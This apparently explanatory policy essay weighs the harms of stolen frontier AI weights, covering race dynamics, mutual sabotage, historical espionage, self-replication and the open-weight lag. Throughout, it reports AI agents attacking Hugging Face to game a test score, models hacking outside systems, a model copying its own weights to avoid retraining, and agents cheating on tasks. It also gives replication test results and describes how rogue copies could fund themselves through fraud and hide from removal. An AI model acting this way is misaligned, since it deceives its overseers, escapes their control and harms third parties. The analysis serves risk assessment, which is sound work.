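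A simple example shows how much a theft could change. Suppose developer A is six months ahead of developer B, counting a month of progress as what either would make in a month without help from AI. A then builds a model that triples its speed, while B continues at normal speed. Over the next six months A makes 18 months of progress and B makes six, so A's lead grows to 18 months.

Suppose B steals the model at the start of those six months. If the lead starts at L months, and A and B work at speeds a and b for t months, the lead at the end is L + (a − b)t. B may get less out of the model than A does, because it has fewer chips or less experience, so the table gives two possible speeds for B after the theft.

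| B's speed | B's progress in six months | A's lead at the end | Time B would then need to reach A's current position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no theft) | 6 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| 2 (theft, partial benefit) | 12 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 3 (theft, full benefit) | 18 months | 6 months | 2 months |

The last column is more alarming. Even if B gets the full benefit, A keeps its original lead measured in ordinary progress. But B now covers that distance three times as fast, so it will match A's current abilities in only two months. Without the theft, A could comfortably spend six months testing its newest model before going further, but after the theft a pause that long would put it behind B.

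Khanna is therefore right to fear that theft could instantly wipe out the American lead in usable AI abilities, but overstates how much it would reduce the lead in research.

The example overstates how much B would depend on theft, because B would have AI models of its own that sped up its research too. If B could already work at twice the normal speed, stealing A's model would raise that to three times, and A would lose six months of its lead instead of 12. The example also assumes that A doesn't improve its research tools during the six months. If A's next model let it work at five times the normal speed and B couldn't steal that one, A's lead would start to grow again.

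### How much AI speeds up AI research now

Multipliers of 3 and 5 are still hypothetical. The most detailed public figures on AI's part in AI research come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. Anthropic rated its research tasks from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports that Claude worked at this level on 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude did at least large chunks of the work on more than 90%, but worked fully autonomously in none of the measured areas.

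These numbers show how much of the work AI does, and a developer can hand over a lot of work without getting much faster. If AI writes the code for an experiment in a minute but the experiment takes a week to run, the researchers still wait a week. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

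A multiplier below 2 makes the race argument much weaker for now. If A worked at twice the normal speed and B at normal speed, a six-month lead would grow to 12 months over half a year. If B stole the model, the lead could stay at six months. But if B's own models already let it work at 1.5 times the normal speed, the theft would leave A's lead only three months shorter than it would otherwise have been. That would help B, but a developer could lose about as much time through a failed training run or a late delivery of chips.

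Some estimates are higher. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a survey in which technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and a figure of roughly 4 times from Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview. These are people's own estimates of their productivity, and they can be compatible with Anthropic's more modest claim about its research as a whole, because faster workers may still have to wait for computing power or for a colleague to decide what to try next. People may also be wrong about how much AI helps them. METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, warns in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that earlier research found it difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

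Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI could make AI research accelerate indefinitely, with no growth in staff or computing. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score, and estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. The reasoning behind that number goes roughly like this:

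1. Developers have recently tripled the efficiency of their training methods each year, while research effort has also roughly tripled each year. Research gets harder, so the next tripling needs about three times as much effort.
2. A tripling in efficiency adds about seven points to the index.
3. If each point adds about 15% to research productivity, seven points roughly triple it, which is just enough to produce the next tripling in the same time.
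4. Above 15%, each tripling arrives sooner than the last.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents. At that rate, seven points would make research a little under twice as productive, so AI would not sustain the acceleration without more people or chips. They add that the gain per point seems to be rising.

The same 9% gives a rough idea of how much a theft might help the thief. A stolen model five points better than the thief's own would make the thief's research about 1.5 times as productive, and one ten points better would make it about 2.4 times as productive. Both the estimate and this use of it are crude. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

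METR also examined the question from inside Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what it meant. But the redactions suggest that Anthropic thinks rivals could speed up by learning how it uses AI, even without the weights.

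The race argument therefore depends mostly on models that don't exist yet, or that only their developers have seen. It still deserves to be taken seriously, since Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading a quarter of it in about six months. METR's review of Anthropic's earlier risk report also points out that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. If that speedup grows quickly, a theft that would shorten the leader's lead by a few months today could shorten it by a year or more fairly soon.

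### Superintelligence and mutual sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known strategic argument about such a race. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They use "superintelligence" to mean AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

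They think a country could get there by fully automating AI research. A developer with one AI system that matched the best human researchers and worked a hundred times as fast could run 10,000 copies of it. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year. They think people who started such a process at full speed would most likely lose control of it, because the safeguards for today's models are unreliable and nobody can safely rehearse the later stages.

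Governments might try it anyway. During the Cold War, some people thought losing to the other side was worse than risking nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues think similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI. By comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere at three in a million.

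Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that rivals will act against a state that gets close to superintelligence. They are in danger whether or not that state keeps control of the technology, so they have a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It describes a ladder of hostile acts that starts with spying, followed by covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and eventually wider conflict. The theft of model weights is on the second rung, with covert sabotage.

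Weight theft fits oddly alongside sabotage in the standoff between rival countries, because sabotage delays the victim's project, while theft leaves it running and helps the thief's. A theft could make the standoff safer if it reassured the thief that it wasn't about to fall hopelessly behind, which would give it less reason to attack a data centre. It could also make the standoff more dangerous by giving a second country the means to automate AI research. The paper gives good reasons to fear the race but doesn't settle which effect would be larger.

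Hendrycks and colleagues don't think fully defending weights against states is realistic. They say it could take years and would drive away talent, because Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the researchers at most American AI companies. They recommend protecting weights from terrorists and from insiders who want to publish them. In their view, public release of a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction "may pose a far greater threat" than theft by a rival superpower. Theirs is the most prominent paper on the dangers of an AI race, yet it ranks misuse by terrorists above theft by a rival, at least for models that could help make such weapons.

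Critics of this version of deterrence mostly attack the comparison with nuclear weapons. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argued in 2025 that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack, whereas this version requires a state to strike first to stop a rival from finishing a project. The forecaster Peter Wildeford objected the same year that governments would struggle to see how close a rival was, or to agree on what counted as too close. A sabotaged project might also recover. These objections seem strong to the extent that progress happens in software, which satellites can't observe. The difficulty of judging a rival's progress also gives states another reason to steal weights, because running a rival's model is one of the better ways to find out how good it is.

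### Whether weak security discourages racing

That last point begins an argument that theft might slow a race down. The first part is about what a state can win, and the second is about what it fears.

Suppose winning the race outright is worth W to a state and losing it outright is worth −L. The difference between winning and losing is W + L, and the larger this difference is, the bigger the risks a state will take. Suppose also that there is a probability q that the loser will quickly steal the winner's model, and that this leaves the two sides equal. The difference then falls to (1 − q)(W + L). If theft were certain, it would make no difference who finished first. Better security lowers q and so increases the reward for racing.

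A forum post called *Hot Take* makes the same argument by considering two extremes. If anybody could steal any model, nobody would have a commercial or military reason to pay for training one, so only philanthropists would do it. If theft were impossible, the first country or company to build human-level AI could dominate the rest, so everybody would race. The post acknowledges as a puzzle that investors had just put $40 billion into OpenAI, even though states could almost certainly steal from the leading developers already.

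Banerjee's account of what thieves can do with a model is a fairly good answer. A state that stole OpenAI's model couldn't easily take its customers, because it would lack the chips to serve them as cheaply. If it tried to sell access to an unreleased model, OpenAI could release that model or a better one. Theft by a state therefore does little damage to the profits investors hope for. The argument applies better to governments that want military power, but private companies are doing most of the racing now, and poor security hasn't deterred them.

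A participant on a forum about AI risk suggested that races get worse when a country can't check whether its rival has a decisive model and fears that it does. Suppose two countries are equally advanced, but each sees a 30% chance that the other is far ahead. If this frightens them enough, both will invest more. Each will then notice the other's investment and invest more again. If they could examine each other's models, they might both relax, as nuclear powers can when they know how many warheads the other side has. On this view, the best outcome might be for the major powers to have access to each other's models.

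Another participant asked whether a country could offer its rival limited access to a model while keeping the weights secure. It could, but the rival would have trouble confirming that it was testing the strongest model, or that nobody had weakened the model for the test. Stealing the weights doesn't fully solve this problem, since the thief can't rule out a better model on another server.

A more serious weakness of the comparison with warheads is that copying a rival's model gives a country the model itself, while counting a rival's warheads adds none to its own arsenal. A model with a high research multiplier also helps its owner build a better one, whereas extra warheads do little to help a country build more. Theft therefore reassures the thief by making it a stronger competitor, which is unlikely to reassure the victim.

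### When strong security arrives

Some commenters in the same discussion objected to comparing a secure world with an insecure one. They argued that what matters is when strong security arrives.

One reply described a hypothetical company that builds a model for commercial reasons and protects it badly. The model speeds up AI research tenfold, and China steals it immediately. The US government then secures the company, which protects later models from theft. But China is already moving much faster, so the United States races towards AI far smarter than humans to stay ahead. In this scenario, weak security didn't discourage anyone from building the model. If the company had been secure earlier, the United States would have had a longer lead, a stronger position in negotiations and more room to delay the most dangerous steps.

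A longer example gives figures for the delay. Country X has an AI system that can automate 90% of AI research and could reach superintelligence in two steps of about four months each. Country Y has a fifth of the computing power, so each step would take it about 20 months. On these central estimates, X should still win easily even if Y has the weights.

But neither country knows the true figures. X's most pessimistic estimate is that Y needs only five months, which is less than the eight months X needs at full speed. X fears losing, so it acts on that estimate and spends as little time as possible on safety. Without the weights, Y would need at least another 12 months to build a similar system. X would then have 17 months even on its most pessimistic estimate, enough to spend more than half of its computing on safety and to negotiate with Y.

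The example shows that a theft can make a country race even when the thief is unlikely to win. It relies on strong assumptions, particularly that a system which automates most AI research leads to superintelligence within months. It also assumes that X would use 17 months well. A government that felt safely ahead might instead spend them trying to make its lead permanent.

There were two main objections to the timing argument. The first was that a developer that hasn't prepared strong security may have to pause to put it in place, which could be useful. The person who suggested this was sceptical of it, especially if progress is fast, and thought the pause might come at a bad time. The second was that strong security against leading states may never arrive. Almost everything people build with modern computers is vulnerable to such states, and no one has managed to protect anything comparable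 from them. If so, the leader will have its weights stolen either early or repeatedly, and can't plan on having a lead.

Of these arguments, the one about timing seems the most convincing for the near future. Weak security hasn't discouraged investment so far, and there is little reason to expect that to change as models become more valuable. The argument that rivals are less afraid when they can see what the other side is doing is a serious one, but inspections could provide some of that reassurance without handing over a research tool.

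### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet atomic project is the best-documented case of a state using stolen secrets to enter a technological race. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American laboratory in Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was nearly a copy of it.

The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimated that the Soviet Union would have needed one to two more years to build an atomic bomb without espionage. A committee of the US Congress had made a similar estimate of at least 18 months in 1951. The Soviet test came four years after the first American one, so spying seems to have cut the delay from five or six years to four. That gain is substantial but smaller than the popular story of a stolen bomb suggests. The Soviet Union had capable physicists, who tested a better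 design of their own in 1951. It also took years to obtain enough uranium and build the reactors, which spies couldn't do.

The effect on the victim is at least as relevant. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was the middle of 1953. The test came as a shock, and five months later President Truman announced that the United States would work on the hydrogen bomb. He could react this way without knowing how much the spies had contributed, because the test showed that the American monopoly was over. If Holloway is right, espionage brought the test forward by a year or two. The race would probably have happened anyway.

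The Soviet case also counts somewhat against the idea that seeing a rival's work has a calming effect. Spies' reports on British and American research helped persuade Soviet leaders to start their own project during the war. A later episode gives the idea only slightly more support. By late 1961 satellite photographs had helped convince American officials that the Soviet Union had very few long-range missiles and that the supposed Soviet lead didn't exist. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles afterward.

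### The F-35

Ladish uses a more recent theft to show how hard it is to keep a determined state out. The United States, he says, spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property behind the F-35 fighter and had strong reasons to protect it. Chinese hackers got into some of the less secure companies working on the aircraft and used them to reach others. They stole many of the plans, which helped China build a similar-looking fighter.

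The theft evidently didn't let China catch up with the United States. The FC-31, the prototype usually called a copy of the F-35, first flew in 2012 with Russian engines. Its military version, the J-35, entered service around 2025, roughly ten years after the F-35. It is hard to say how long the J-35 would have taken without the stolen plans, because China was also developing and learning from another stealth fighter at the time. There is little sign that the theft made the United States hurry its next fighter or test it less.

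Both thefts gave the thief instructions that took years to carry out. Stolen weights are ready to run, so the immediate gain in ability should come much faster than it did for Soviet physicists or Chinese engineers. Building the next model is more like the historical cases, because the thief again needs factories and skilled people. But unlike a bomb design, a stolen model can do some of the research for its successor. These two cases therefore become less reliable guides as research multipliers rise.

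## The view that self-replication is the gravest harm

People who consider self-replication the gravest harm worry about a stolen model that nobody can switch off. Once a model can replicate autonomously and has copies running in enough places, shutting one down achieves little, because the others can make more. A state that steals a model to win the AI race, or a gang that steals one to rob companies, can still switch it off.

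The copies can be a serious problem even if they aren't very destructive at first. If they are hard to remove, they will keep doing harm, and somebody could later make them more capable.

### From a stolen file to self-sustaining copies

An AI system that started inside a developer's data centre would have to get through five stages. If people stole its weights, some of these stages would be much easier.

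| Stage | What the system has to do | What a theft changes |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain the weights | Copy a well-guarded file out of the developer's network | The thief has already done it |
| Obtain computers | Rent machines or break into them | The thief supplies the first ones |
| Run a copy | Install the model and its supporting software | The thief does this in order to use the model |
| Get more computers | Earn or steal money for them, or break into more | Very little |
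| Survive removal | Keep running while owners, companies and police try to shut copies down | The developer can't cut off access |

In August 2024 a forum essayist asked several AI safety researchers about losing control of open-weight models. Most were much less concerned about that than about losing control of a model inside a developer, usually because they expected developers' private models to stay well ahead of any outside. Theft undermines this common reason for not worrying, because it could put one of those private models outside the developer.

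*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes how a careless thief might lose control of a stolen model. In one scenario, an American developer has a model that makes its AI research about ten times as fast, but it doesn't trust its safeguards and plans to pause for at least a few months. A foreign state then steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, uses the model to build more powerful ones without proper safeguards, and loses control. In a companion scenario, the developer continues instead of pausing, and its safety staff fear that the model will hack its way out and copy itself to a remote data centre.

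Wasil and colleagues wrote these scenarios to test the US government's readiness, and they call the takeover in the companion scenario "quite unlikely" on its own. The theft scenario also depends on the thief racing, so much of the danger comes from the race. Theft matters because the developer can no longer protect anyone by pausing.

A thief might instead release self-copying agents on purpose. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) points out that criminals and state-backed groups already spread self-copying malware and would have reasons to add AI to it. An AI agent could look for weaknesses its makers didn't know about and adapt when defenders respond.

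A state that had stolen a frontier model would have a strong reason not to release it deliberately. Every infected machine would hold the weights, so anyone who found one could take a copy, and investigators would have evidence of the theft. A criminal gang has less to lose, so deliberate release seems more likely once the weights have passed from the original thief to somebody else.

In the remaining case, self-exfiltration, the model steals its own weights and has to complete every stage in the table alone. A model stolen by people might also escape from the thieves, whose security could easily be worse than the developer's.

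### What models can do in tests

The UK's AI Security Institute has 20 evaluations of the skills a model would need to replicate itself, such as buying computing power from a cloud company and passing the identity checks that financial services require. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 of these evaluations, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models did best at getting money and computers, but struggled to copy themselves onto the computers and stay there.

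The tasks are simplified, and the institute thinks current models are unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete many steps in sequence without anyone noticing. If a model had an independent 60% chance of passing each of five stages, it would pass all five about 8% of the time.

In the same tests, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 kinds of task. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a 7% chance of success per attempt is enough to meet that standard. But a system that can retry easily may not need to be reliable.

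The models failed the identity checks completely, and the AI Security Institute concluded that they would have serious trouble using ordinary financial services without human help. A thief could provide that help by opening a few accounts for a stolen model, which would remove one of the clearest obstacles in these results.

Air and colleagues, of the research group Palisade, tested whether models could do several of the steps in one go. They told ten models to break into a server with a deliberate weakness and set up a working copy of an AI model there. An attempt counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. Many attempts ended with the model refusing, so the table gives the success rate with and without refusals.

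| Model | Success when the model didn't refuse | Success in all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B (open-weight) | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B (open-weight) | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 33% | 27% |

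The middle column is the relevant one for theft, because a thief can easily remove refusals. The success rate of Anthropic's models rose quickly, from 6% to 81% between the releases of May 2025 and February 2026. However, the Claude and GPT models were installing a weaker model, Qwen3.5-122B, rather than copying themselves, because the researchers didn't have their weights. To copy itself, a stolen Opus 4.6 would probably have to move a much larger file and have fewer machines to run on.

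Air and colleagues also showed that copies could make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with a single instruction. It broke into a machine in the United States and started a copy there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the Finnish copy then reached one in India. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers stopped it. This was a single demonstration, and copying was less reliable in repeated tests. The larger Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of first copies, 9% of second ones and 6% of third ones, excluding refusals.

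The servers were easy targets. Each had a single simple weakness and no defences, and stored login details where an intruder could find them. The researchers told the agent where to find each server and made sure the server had a powerful enough processor. On the real internet, an agent would have to find suitable machines itself. Air and colleagues did not test this step, which they think is probably the main bottleneck.

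A rough calculation shows how much the success rate matters. A population of copies grows only if each copy makes more than one new copy, on average, before somebody removes it. If a copy finds *n* suitable machines in its lifetime and succeeds on a fraction *p* of them, it makes *np* new copies, so growth requires *np* > 1. At a success rate of 6%, each copy would have to find about 17 suitable machines. At 33% it would need just over three, and at 81% between one and two.

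Those success rates would be lower against servers with ordinary defences. There could also be almost no suitable machines for a very large model, in which case it couldn't spread this way even if it were excellent at hacking, and would have to rent computers instead.

### Agents that got out in 2026

Accidents provide some evidence about better-defended targets. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a hacking test at OpenAI on systems meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

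The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also took login credentials and some private data. The following week, they gained administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an attack on Hugging Face by AI agents and doesn't mention any copying of model weights. The agents were trying to get a passing score on a test that many of them couldn't pass honestly. They expected a scoring program to check how they got their answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program worked. OpenAI's version of the program didn't make that check, so the attack gained them nothing.

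Breaking into computers is therefore less of an obstacle than the easy targets in Air's study might suggest, at least for a frontier model without its usual safeguards. But the agents still depended on OpenAI's computers. Wijk and colleagues attribute the decline in attack activity by 12 July partly to many test runs ending, including those of the attack's main coordinators. OpenAI began stopping the remaining runs on 19 July. If the agents had been running from stolen weights on their own machines, their runs would not have ended with a test, and OpenAI could not have stopped them.

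Other developers have had similar accidents. Claude models broke into outside organisations as early as April 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. One of the models also tried to access money without authorisation and put malicious code into a public software repository. Axios reports that Meta also disclosed a case in which its models hacked real systems during testing. The Center for AI Safety thinks the damage at OpenAI and Anthropic was limited, and neither account mentions a model copying its weights.

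### Whether a model would try

A model that can replicate itself may never try to. All the successful models in Air's study were following instructions, and the AI Security Institute found no evidence of models attempting to self-replicate spontaneously, even as their scores rose.

Models have tried to copy their weights in more artificial tests. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model copied its weights in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. This shows that a model can behave this way under particular conditions, but the experiment didn't measure how often those conditions would arise in ordinary use.

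Another argument is that models will increasingly copy themselves as a means to other goals, because an agent with a long task is more likely to finish it if it keeps running and has plenty of computing power. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, about a separate METR study of rogue deployments inside AI companies, points to training, in which developers reward models for solving problems very aggressively or, more precisely, for convincing people that they have. METR found that agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. The Hugging Face agents fit this account fairly well, since they attacked another company for the sake of a test score without being told to.

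The agents' behaviour also depended heavily on how OpenAI was running them. Some agents found the message board, recognised the attack as unethical and declined to join. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised its infrastructure in the same kind of hacking test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. A thief who took only the weights would have neither and, if in a hurry, might not build replacements. I think this is the best evidence for the careless-thief route.

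A model's inclination to replicate also doesn't have to come from the developer's training. The thief can tell the model to replicate, as Air and colleagues did, or the inclination can arise through selection. The forum post *Personality Self-Replicators* discusses agents built with OpenClaw, a program that keeps an agent's character and aims in ordinary text files. Such an agent can produce a second agent with the same aims by setting up a new server, installing the program and copying the files across. If copies vary, those better at spreading become more common, whatever their makers intended.

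These agents don't copy any weights. Those that use a commercial model depend on its provider, which can cut them off once it notices them. With stolen weights, they would no longer need the provider, but they would have to find much more powerful computers.

### How large a rogue population could become

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, 2024) is the best-known attempt to work out how large a population of self-replicating AIs could grow. METR found no decisive barrier to a population of thousands or even millions of human-equivalents, each being enough AI to do the work of one human professional.

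In METR's estimate, rogue AI systems could fund themselves through business email compromise, in which fraudsters pose as a boss or supplier and get someone to send a payment to the wrong account. METR calculated that with 5% of that market, the AI systems would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They could spend it on computers, using shell companies to get past basic identity checks. They could also buy gaming graphics cards, which METR thought made up about a tenth of the computing available for running AI models. To avoid removal, they could spread themselves over many small, hidden clusters. After talking to specialists, METR concluded that competent systems could probably hide most of these clusters.

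This is an estimate of what very capable systems could do, and it depends heavily on the models being "competent". They would have to be good at fraud, buying hardware and staying anonymous, all for months. The income is also less secure than it looks, because by the time a stolen model can run such scams unaided, human criminals will probably have similar models and compete for the same victims, while banks tighten their checks on payments.

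Ånestrand's *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025) turns the idea into a dated scenario. Rogue systems appear in mid-2026, after a developer openly releases a capable model, and number about 100,000 by November. Around 70% of these early systems try to earn money, 20% engage in cyberwarfare and 3% have destructive aims. In early 2027 China steals a much stronger American model, which then leaks to others and replaces most of the early rogue systems. The rogue population grows to about a million.

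The numbers are guesses. In this scenario, the rogue population exists before any theft, and the theft makes it larger and more capable. That order of events may be the more realistic one, since Air's study found that downloadable models could already copy themselves under easy conditions.

### Hardware, removal and damage

One objection is that frontier models need too much hardware to spread like ordinary malware. Few servers on the internet have suitable processors, and the largest models need several working together. Air and colleagues reply that smaller models are improving quickly. Qwen3.6-27B needed one processor that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, so a copy would have to earn about $24 to $48 a day to cover its rent. They also suggest that a capable system could distil itself into a smaller model or run another smaller model in its place.

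The reply only partly works, because a smaller model would usually be worse at earning money and avoiding removal. A thief who wanted a model small enough to spread widely could download an open-weight one instead. Theft would add most to the risk if a few large copies in rented data centres directed many smaller ones, but defenders could then concentrate on the large copies.

Another objection is that people would find the copies and shut them down. A copy moves a very large file, keeps an expensive processor busy and searches networks for new targets, and defenders can see all of this. But companies that run AI models do similar things every day, and the agents in Air's study varied how they moved the files and set up the copies. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while the typical company takes ten days to detect an intrusion.

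That comparison makes removal look harder than it may be. If copies doubled every hour, one would become a million in 20 hours, so they would run out of suitable machines long before the ten days were up. The machines' owners would also notice fairly soon that their costly processors were running something else. Rented computers are a bigger problem because their owners are being paid and have little reason to investigate.

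OpenAI's experience suggests that monitoring could help a lot but that people may not act on what it shows. In late May, weeks before the attack, one of its teams saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. The company later found that if its existing monitoring of models' reasoning had been running on those tests, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. No such monitoring would cover a thief's copy. Even inside AI companies, METR expects rogue deployments to become harder to remove, and Vermes reports in *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* that METR thinks they could become substantially more robust within months.

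The Conficker worm shows that software can be very hard to eradicate without being catastrophic. It infected millions of computers from late 2008. Security companies and internet authorities worked together to block its makers from controlling it, yet it remained on hundreds of thousands of machines years later. Its makers never used it for the enormous attack many people feared.

The same could be true of rogue AI. One participant in a forum debate argued that roughly human-level systems could survive on their own, but expected the world to shut them out of most of the supply of AI processors. The participant also thought that a takeover or significant damage would probably require much greater abilities or resources. A million copies that could only run scams would be expensive and infuriating, but they would do far less harm than a pandemic.

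Defenders could also use developers' newer models against the copies. The copies would have trouble training a successor on scattered or hidden computers, so they might fall further behind the newer models every year.

People can improve an old model after it has spread. A forum commenter gave the example of Meta's Llama 3 model with 405 billion weights, published in July 2024. In February 2025 researchers released just 1,000 worked examples that could cheaply turn a model of that kind into one that reasons step by step. Nobody could have tested for that improvement when Meta published the weights. People might improve a stolen model in the same way, so its abilities on the day of the theft are a poor guide to the most it could ever do.

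Self-replication would be worse than misuse only if the copies could do enormous damage as well as survive. They might become that dangerous by improving themselves, or because someone ordered them to attack after they had already spread everywhere. The first possibility requires AI that can do research with far less computing power than its developer has. The second is misuse with many more agents, and it would be hard to stop even after the police caught whoever gave the order.

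## The view that theft adds little to existing risks

Anyone can already download a model that helps with hacking and AI research and can copy itself onto poorly protected machines. Sceptics conclude that stealing a frontier model causes little harm that wasn't coming anyway. They can accept that such a model is dangerous, but they argue that it, or something close to it, will soon be available without theft.

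### Why marginal harm is the right measure

Suppose a gang uses a stolen model to take $100 million from small companies, and could have taken $80 million of that with an open-weight model. The marginal harm of stealing the weights is then only $20 million. Anyone deciding how much to spend on protecting weights needs that figure rather than the total, because better protection wouldn't have prevented the other $80 million in losses.

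The marginal harm from a theft also depends on timing. If a theft lets a group carry out an attack in March that it would otherwise have carried out in September, the marginal harm is that of suffering the damage six months sooner, plus any damage that defenders' fixes would have prevented by September.

OpenAI reasoned this way when it released gpt-oss in 2025. Another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level in biology, so the company concluded that its own release might add only a little risk. But every developer can compare its model with the last one published, and many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. The reasoning is also hard to check, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the theft or release.

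### How far behind open-weight models are

Much of the sceptics' case depends on the open-weight lag, the time the best open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has measured this lag for general ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured it for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate for hacking. 80,000 Hours gives a figure for Chinese models, most of which are open-weight.

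| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability of the best open-weight and closed models | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability of two leading open-weight models and earlier closed ones | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 and earlier closed models | 6 to 7 months |
| 80,000 Hours, 2026 | Chinese and American models on dozens of tests | about 6.5 months |

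For its May estimate, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of simulations that allowed for error in the scores. This test is generous to open models, and the lag grew to six months when Epoch AI required the open model's actual score to be higher.

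The lag can look even longer in the same data. Open-weight models trailed by an average of eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. The open model GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In longer attacks on simulated networks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so open models seem to have been catching up in hacking, while the lag on Epoch AI's measure of general capabilities grew slightly, from three months to four.

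The 80,000 Hours figure compares two countries rather than open and closed models, and the podcast episode it comes from doesn't explain the method, but it is close to the other three. Together, the four figures suggest that somebody will publish a rough equivalent of a newly released closed model in four to eight months.

### How long a stolen model stays special

The lag limits how long a stolen model stays ahead of those anyone can download. Suppose an open-weight model catches up *L* months after the closed model's release. If the thief takes the weights *a* months after release and needs *s* months to get them running, the thief's advantage lasts *L* − *a* − *s* months. The table assumes that setup takes one month.

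| When the thief takes the weights | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months | Lag of 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months after release | 1 month | 4 months | 7 months |
| On the day of release | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| 3 months before release | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |

A thief who is slow, or who steals a model that has been on sale for a while, may gain almost nothing. Sceptics make the same point in reply to Nevo, who said that an ageing model is still good enough for somebody who wants to do something terrible. He is right about what the old model can do, but once an open-weight model can do it too, that person no longer needs the stolen copy. Nevo's argument still holds for harm done before open-weight models catch up, or for abilities those models never gain.

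### Why stolen weights are hard to sell

A thief would also struggle to make money. Anyone selling access to a stolen model would lack the chips to match the developer's prices and would have to compete with open-weight models that are legal and cheap. AISI compared costs on hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. In one pair, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents.

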